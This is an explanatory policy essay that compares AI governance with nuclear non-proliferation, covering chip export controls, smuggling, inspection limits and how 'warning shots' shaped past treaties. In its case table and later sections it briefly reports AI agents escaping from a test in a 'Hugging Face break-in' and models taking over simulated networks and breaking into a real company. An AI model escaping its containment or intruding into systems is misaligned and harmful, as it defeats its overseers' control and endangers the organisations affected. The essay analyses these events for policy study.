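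Adapting a published model is also cheap. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of fine-tuning a published one at as little as $200. Fine-tuning a model as large as K3 would cost more, but even $100,000 would be a small fraction of its training cost.

Chip controls can therefore help restrict who creates a leading model, but they do much less to restrict who uses one after its developer publishes it. They still limit how many copies a user can run at once. A criminal group with 16 chips can run one copy of K3, while a government that wants to run thousands at once needs a data centre.

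### How cheaper training weakens the controls

Physics sets a lower limit on how much highly enriched uranium a given bomb design needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers improve their algorithms. Each operation also gets cheaper as chips improve. If training a dangerous model costs $100 million today and the cost halves every eight months, it will cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four. Many small companies could then train the model, even under a control that had at first limited it to a few large ones.

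Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to license ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues advise against this and would control only the high-end chips in data centres. They accept that people will become able to achieve many risky abilities with "ungovernable" computing power. On this view, controls affect when an ability spreads and who gets it first, and society has to use the delay to build defences. The fall in costs so far is well documented, but researchers can only forecast how long it will continue and whether defences will be ready in time.

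### American chip controls in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed one of these restrictions. Officials now consider licence applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default. A seller can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

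In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also limiting purchases. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

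Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping them. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), which quotes a Georgetown researcher who thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips.

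The licensing process also had problems. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company to assemble H200 servers, although the company's office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted firm.

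#### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

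A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 760 H200s roughly five to ten years, but the same chips could run more than 40 copies of K3 at once. The rule therefore limits training much more tightly than use.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there high. It formally removed the January 2025 control on closed models' weights.

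| How a Chinese company gets computing power or a model | American rule, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buys chips better than the H200 | BIS presumes it will refuse a licence |
| Buys H200s or weaker restricted chips | Case-by-case licence; Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s |
| Rents chips in another country | Exporter needs a licence above the equivalent of about 760 H200s |
| Downloads a published model | No restriction |

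#### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore has confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

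Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The United States had also put diplomacy first with Pakistan in the 1980s.

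### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies are clearly short of computing power, but it is much harder to show that the shortage has made their models worse.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and run leading models (FDD, 2025). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models. It argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power because developers can make their models more efficient.

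The lag of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking could be the delay that the controls were supposed to cause, or evidence that the delay is too short to matter. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, and money, talent and distillation also affect the lag.

Leaks in the controls make the evidence even harder to interpret. Technopolis News states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. It gives no technical evidence, but the American government has made a similar accusation about Moonshot and data centres in Thailand. If these claims are true, the lag reflects controls that companies could get around, and stricter controls might increase it.

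The American controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train models, but they may also have encouraged the release of open-weight models. The shortage of computing power is one reason Chinese developers publish weights.

The November rule should provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind on the same tests over the next year or two, the restriction on rented chips will be a likely cause. If the lag stays the same, either computing power matters less than the rule's supporters believe or Chinese companies have found other sources of it.

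### What inspectors could verify

A treaty limiting large training runs would need inspections. Inspectors could find large data centres through satellite images and electricity use, count the chips, and check serial numbers against an international register. They would then know how much computing power a site had, but not what its operators were using it for.

Operators could also report how many hours their chips had run and how they had connected them. A hypothetical site has 10,000 H200s, and its records account for 95% of their use over 30 days. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours. That is at most about 1% of the computation needed for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but more than enough to fine-tune a published model. At a site with a million chips, the unexplained 5% would be enough for the whole training run in a month or two. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty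 at large plutonium plants.

Inspectors would have to monitor the chips' work to learn what they were computing. Sastry and colleagues think countries would probably find current methods of doing this too intrusive to accept. Even a visit to count chips might reveal commercial or military secrets. They describe possible technology that would let an inspector learn only whether a computation had followed the rules, much as "information barriers" let nuclear inspectors confirm facts about a warhead without seeing its design. This is still a research idea, and they suggest trials like those of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring each other's underground explosions.

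A later AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies without waiting for new technology. Auditors could ask what each training run was for. But both governments would have to let outsiders into their most valuable companies, and the auditors could miss a secret project elsewhere.

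No inspection of chips could reliably find copies of a model. A careful inspector may notice a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

The original AI Frontiers critique, published in June 2025, describes the nuclear system as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them, and the critique argues that chips will not meet this condition for long. It predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make comparable chips, because the controls make doing so more profitable. It also cites reports of large-scale smuggling.

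They also object that a bomb's value is almost all or nothing. Even one crude weapon changes how other states treat its owner, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. This difference weakens the case for denying a country AI completely, but it arguably strengthens the case for delay, since keeping a rival a generation behind has some value every year.

It also makes slightly older models more useful. The article argues that governments have less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open-weight models a few months behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. That was speculation in 2025. Epoch AI's work on Firefox has since shown that an open-weight model can produce working attacks, at least when skilled people use it.

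The critics would regulate AI through existing bodies and standards, as governments regulate aviation and medicines. Standards could make companies more careful, but someone who had downloaded a model could ignore them.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) takes a position between these two. He accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

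Chipmaking machines are a promising chokepoint because so few companies supply them. Just Security doubts that export controls can still determine who leads in AI, but accepts that they impose real costs and delays in chipmaking equipment. Large clusters of rented chips are another possible chokepoint, because their operators can identify their customers. Controls at both points take effect before a developer has a model to publish.

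Khawam and the critics could agree on most of the evidence so far: chip production is concentrated, some chips get past the controls, and running a published model takes far less computing power than training one. The case for chip controls depends more on two forecasts, that China will need years to make enough competitive chips of its own and that leading models will still need huge amounts of computing power. If either is wrong, chip controls will delay the spread of dangerous AI for much less time than uranium controls delayed the spread of nuclear weapons.

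## What separated the demonstrations that led to restraint from those that led to spread

The harm a demonstration causes does not reliably predict how governments will respond. Hiroshima killed far more people than any of the later events, but years of talks afterward produced no limit on the bomb. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, killed one Japanese fisherman within the year. Within a decade, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

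| Case | What it showed | Who saw it | Advantage for an owner? | Bottleneck | Rules that followed | Who had the technology next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | One bomb can destroy a city | Everyone | Yes | Fissile material | None; talks failed | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fallout travels far beyond a test site | Everyone | Yes, lighter hydrogen bombs | Fissile material | Testing pause, 1958; test ban, 1963 | Britain, 1957 (hydrogen bomb) |
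| Cuba, 1962 | A crisis can nearly start a nuclear war | Everyone, in part | Disputed | Fissile material | Hotline and test ban, 1963; Latin American treaty, 1967 | China, 1964 |
| India's test, 1974 | A research reactor can supply a bomb | Everyone | Yes | Fissile material | Export guidelines, 1978 | South Africa and Pakistan |
| False alarms, 1979–83 | Warning systems can fail | Mostly officials | No | Fissile material | None directly | Nobody as a result |
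| Germ-weapon warnings, 1990s | Germs might kill thousands cheaply | Everyone, including al-Qaeda | Yes, for terrorists | Skill and dangerous strains | None | Al-Qaeda tried and failed |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | A model can hack at expert level | Everyone, through test reports | Yes | Secret weights | Voluntary testing; a brief export order | OpenAI, in part, within 23 days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents can escape from a test | Everyone | Partly | Secret weights | OpenAI's own rules; no law so far | Unclear |
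| Kimi K3, July 2026 | An open model can come within months of the best | Everyone | Yes | Chips for training; none for copies | None on published weights | Anyone who downloads it |

Most of these events showed an advantage as well as a danger, including some that led to agreements. Restraint was more likely when governments could reduce the danger and keep the advantage. Fallout was a by-product of tests like Castle Bravo, and governments could release much less of it by testing underground. The hotline made accidental war less likely without requiring either side to give up a warhead. After India's test, the exporting countries adopted restrictions that fell mostly on their customers. At Hiroshima the destruction was itself the advantage, so an agreement would have required somebody to give up the weapon.

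A few governments have given up weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1987 to give up their medium-range missiles, the United States renounced germ weapons when it already had nuclear ones, and South Africa dismantled its bombs after the threats around it had faded. Fear was at most a secondary reason for these decisions. Each government either received something in return or no longer had much need for the weapon.

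The Hugging Face break-in is more like Castle Bravo than Hiroshima. An agent that escapes from a test is useless to its developer, so OpenAI could improve its monitoring and keep building models. Claude Mythos is closer to Hiroshima, because defenders and attackers can use the same skill to find flaws.

How soon others caught up depended largely on what they needed to obtain. The Soviet Union and Pakistan needed years to obtain fissile material. OpenAI matched part of Mythos's ability within weeks because it had already done most of the work. Others had Kimi K3's abilities as soon as they downloaded the model.

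The obvious weakness of this explanation is that it comes from looking at the outcomes first. But it does predict that governments will find it easier to agree on monitoring and containing AI models than on limiting their capabilities. An early treaty that capped capabilities but left out monitoring would be evidence against the explanation.

### Three reactor accidents

The fastest agreement followed an accident in civilian nuclear power. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after that. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for government experts to draft two international conventions urgently, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The experts could work from voluntary guidelines that the agency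 had already written. Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

One convention requires a country to report a nuclear accident at once if radioactive material might cross a border and endanger people elsewhere. The other, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, helps countries ask each other for experts and equipment. A country that receives a request decides whether to help and on what terms.

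Governments could agree on the two conventions quickly partly because the conventions required so little of them. Neither required any state to give up a reactor or make one safer. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report from the US Congress's audit office, noted that the agreements did not cover accident prevention. In the preamble to the notification treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), governments said they wanted more cooperation in "the safe development and use of nuclear energy". The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect and did so a month later. Any member can leave on a year's notice. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

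Rules about the reactors themselves took much longer. Five years after the Chernobyl explosion, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that no agreement made any safety standard compulsory, and that some countries, including the United States, regarded compulsory standards as an infringement of sovereignty. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety commits its members to a high level of safety but sets no specific targets for reactors.

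Seven years before Chernobyl, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. No treaty followed. The United States could retrain its operators and tighten its regulations without any other country's consent, and no other country had suffered harm. Even the 1986 convention probably would not have required the United States to report such an accident, because reporting is voluntary unless a dangerous release threatens to cross a border.

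The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 received the highest rating on the international accident scale, the same as Chernobyl. But governments already had rules on notification and assistance, and the remaining reforms were expensive. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention to require existing reactors, as well as new ones, to meet safety targets. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China, India and the United States rejected proposals of this kind as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In February 2015 diplomats from 77 countries settled for a non-binding declaration, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

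Some effects of these accidents don't show up in a count of treaties. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed their last reactors by 1990. Germany decided after Fukushima to shut all its reactors, and the last ones closed in 2023. American regulators approved no new reactor between Three Mile Island and 2012, although orders had already collapsed in the 1970s as costs rose. Three Mile Island may have prevented the construction of more reactors than the two conventions that followed Chernobyl did.

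A country can give up nuclear power on its own because doing so doesn't put it in danger from a neighbour that keeps its reactors. Most of the cost is paying for other electricity. Giving up a weapon alone is riskier, since a rival may keep one. AI falls somewhere between the two. A government might willingly give up an unreliable product, but it will hesitate to give up a model that a rival could use to help its army or break into the government's computers.

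### Two tests for warning shots

Researchers have published two tests for predicting when a warning shot will work. The narrower one predicts only international agreements, and draws mainly on reactor accidents, the damage to the ozone layer and Covid-19. It lists five conditions:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
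- governments whose interests point the same way
- a solution that is ready to adopt

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did not, because it caused no harm across borders, and neither did Fukushima, because the governments' interests diverged afterward. The test sorts these accidents correctly, but this is weak evidence for it because it was largely fitted to them. The weapons cases and the Hugging Face break-in are a fairer check.

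| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Solution ready | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | From January 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | From March 1946 | None |
| Castle Bravo | Weak | Yes | Yes | Not at first | No | After 4 and 9 years |
| Cuba | Weak | Yes | Threatened only | By mid-1963 | Yes | Within 10 months |
| India's test | Yes | Yes | No | Among exporters | Mostly | After 4 years |
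| Hugging Face | Weak | Yes | Little | No | Partly | None after 21 weeks |

Hiroshima eventually met four of the five conditions but produced no agreement. India's test harmed nobody abroad, yet the exporters still tightened their rules. The Cuban missile crisis never became a catastrophe, and the two leaders dealt with each other mostly through letters and private messages. Only the alignment of interests matches the outcome in every case. It is also the hardest condition to judge in advance, because observers often learn that interests were aligned only when governments sign an agreement.

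The conditions are more useful for explaining how quickly governments reached agreement. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft test ban that left out underground tests in August 1962, which helps explain why the negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days the following year. The experts who met after Chernobyl already had the IAEA's guidelines to work from. That is a reason to draft AI agreements and train inspectors before an accident, even if nobody can say whether the accident will make governments willing to use them.

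The other test has eight criteria for whether a warning shot would lead to action strong enough to stop the development of superintelligence. The event has to be likely, early enough to matter, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it. It has to provoke a backlash against further AI development instead of enthusiasm for it. And somebody has to have a suitable policy ready.

Of the criteria, backlash best explains why Hiroshima led to spread rather than restraint. The bombing was vivid, sudden and unexpected, and its cause was clear, but it made governments want bombs. An AI disaster could also fail to produce a backlash if it convinced people that they needed more AI. After a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, companies would offer AI systems to defend the grid. After an engineered pandemic, it might be impossible to prove that a model had helped create the disease.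 Armies that gain from a new AI weapon have little reason to turn against it, and their rivals will probably want to copy it.

Claude Mythos fits this pattern. Anthropic announced the danger and, on the same day, a programme for using the model in defence. Kimi K3 attracted so many customers that its developer ran out of computing power.

The criterion is less reliable for predicting what governments will do once there is a backlash. Castle Bravo provoked a worldwide backlash and met nearly every other criterion, but testing did not stop for more than four years, and it later moved underground. India's explosion killed nobody and turned few people against nuclear technology itself, but exporters still restricted the technology because they were alarmed about who might get it next. The 1987 missile treaty did not follow any single dramatic event that would have met the criterion.

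One difficulty is that backlash can have several targets. After Castle Bravo, people were angry about fallout, and governments addressed that. After the Hugging Face break-in, the obvious target was careless testing, so a company could respond by testing more carefully. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence need the public to object to the technology's growing power, which is a larger and less natural conclusion to draw from an accident that hurt no one.

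Neither test includes enforcement as a separate factor, though it matters greatly for open-weight models. Suppose an attack using Kimi K3 convinced every government on the same day that releasing it had been a mistake. The event would be vivid, the cause clear, the interests aligned and the backlash fierce. The governments could prevent the next release, but they could not recover the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

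This comparison rests on a small, hand-picked sample. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and a dozen cases can cover at most 12 of them, so many explanations will fit. The cases also overlap, because Castle Bravo and Cuba both contributed to the same test ban. The sample probably favors events that had consequences, because those are more likely to be famous and scares that changed nothing are easy to forget. The three AI cases are less than a year old, so their outcomes may still change.

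### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Specialists disagree about whether to compare AI with nuclear weapons at all, and much of the research comes from people who find the comparison useful. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorted the 43 resulting works into four topics: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and safety rules within countries.

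Hatz's central finding is that researchers can learn from the differences in an analogy as well as the similarities. Sometimes they can adapt a concept from nuclear history. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that an attack would bring its own destruction. Some researchers now propose an AI version in which each country could sabotage the other's data centres, which would deter both from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. Researchers can also learn what will fail, as when they examine how the IAEA inspects uranium and conclude that an identical agency could not inspect software. The analogy also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since anyone who proposes international ownership of the largest AI data centres can point out that the American government seriously considered something similar for uranium in 1946.

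The sabotage idea shows the method's value and its limits. The method leads researchers to ask what each country could threaten, and data centres are a reasonable answer while a model is in training. But once the developer has published the weights, bombing its data centre achieves very little.

The review's selection rules favour the analogy's supporters. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or covered no nuclear case in enough detail, which would exclude some critics who think the comparison is a waste of time. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but not of how often their lessons are right. Hatz acknowledges the deeper problem that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

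Critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions. In the Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that inspectors can discover secret nuclear work from tiny traces of material, while software leaves nothing comparable. They would rather regulate AI as governments regulate medicines, with staged releases and audits. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That was fair in 2023, but it is out of date now that models have taken over simulated company networks and broken into a real company. Those events still fall well short of proving a threat to human survival.

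*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects to the analogy mainly because nuclear power and nuclear weapons are easier to tell apart than peaceful and harmful AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, but the same AI model might help one chemist find a drug and another make a nerve agent. The article overstates the contrast a little, since India got its first plutonium from a research reactor, but an inspector can at least ask what happened to the plutonium.

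Klyman and Piliero propose limiting how governments behave instead of what they possess. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from colliding, without giving up any ships. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking, though American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. Nuclear history includes similar limits, since the 1963 test ban restricted testing but not the possession of weapons. The weakness of this approach for AI is that agreements between governments don't bind criminals and terrorists who have downloaded a model.

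Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful where it draws attention to how much power one person can have, although her article's subtitle says that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Missiles kill within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, through people who misuse it. Gibbons also quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful and improvable capability.

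This last objection is the strongest one against any plan that treats AI models like bombs. It weakens the counter-argument about demonstrations much less, because that argument is about how governments react when they see a rival's power, and public release makes the predicted spread easier.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting, funded by the Future of Life Institute, at which more than 60 specialists found the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete". In a paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and might instead spread gradually through armies and economies, as electricity did. There would then be no single shock to bring governments to a treaty or to start a race.

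Even a great breakthrough might go unrecognised at first. Panda recalls that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test in 1949, but analysts argued about whether they came from a bomb, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that they did. A model running in a company's data centre is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

The events of 2026 fit Panda's suggestion so far. Claude Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and Kimi K3 came within four months of each other. Each alarmed officials, but the argument about what to do is still unsettled.

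### Which differences make AI harder to restrain

The ease of copying matters most, because a developer that regrets publishing a model cannot take back the copies, whereas a government can dismantle its bombs, as South Africa did.

Another factor is uncertainty about what to control. The IAEA can specify roughly how much plutonium is enough for a bomb. Panda points out that nobody can specify a comparable amount of computing power, because a model's danger also depends on its data, design and training. Inspectors need a threshold to enforce, and any threshold for AI will soon be out of date.

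Restraint would also cost more for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers notes, whereas AI could be useful in almost every industry. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres above $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. More people therefore stand to lose money from a pause, and a government cannot stop the work just by cancelling its own programme.

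### Which differences make it easier

Some of the same facts also make restriction easier. Companies have to obey the law of the countries where they operate, whereas no authority could order the Soviet Union to stop. The American government shut off two leading models in one evening, though its legal grounds were doubtful. Participants at the February meeting thought it should rely partly on existing corporate and liability law. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, similarly argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international institutions. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so domestic law in those two countries could cover much of AI development.

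Losing control of an advanced model would also hurt whoever built it. A developer who believes this danger is real therefore has a reason to slow down that the owner of a bomb lacks.

Governments can also restrain AI partially. A country that postponed its most advanced models could keep using the ones it had, so it would give up less than if it abandoned AI altogether. But the models already in use might themselves be dangerous.

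Delay also helps more with dangerous AI than with nuclear weapons, at least against hacking. Programmers can use an extra six months to repair software, but that time would do little to protect a city from a nuclear bomb.

Most of these advantages apply to the few companies that train the largest models and keep the weights secret. Officials can find those companies, inspect them and order them to stop, and each has something to lose. The difficulties are worst after a developer publishes a dangerous model, or once training is cheap enough for many groups. Nuclear history is a reasonable guide to bargaining between governments over the next generation of closed models, but a poor guide to controlling open-weight ones, because no nuclear power has ever made its weapons freely available to everyone.
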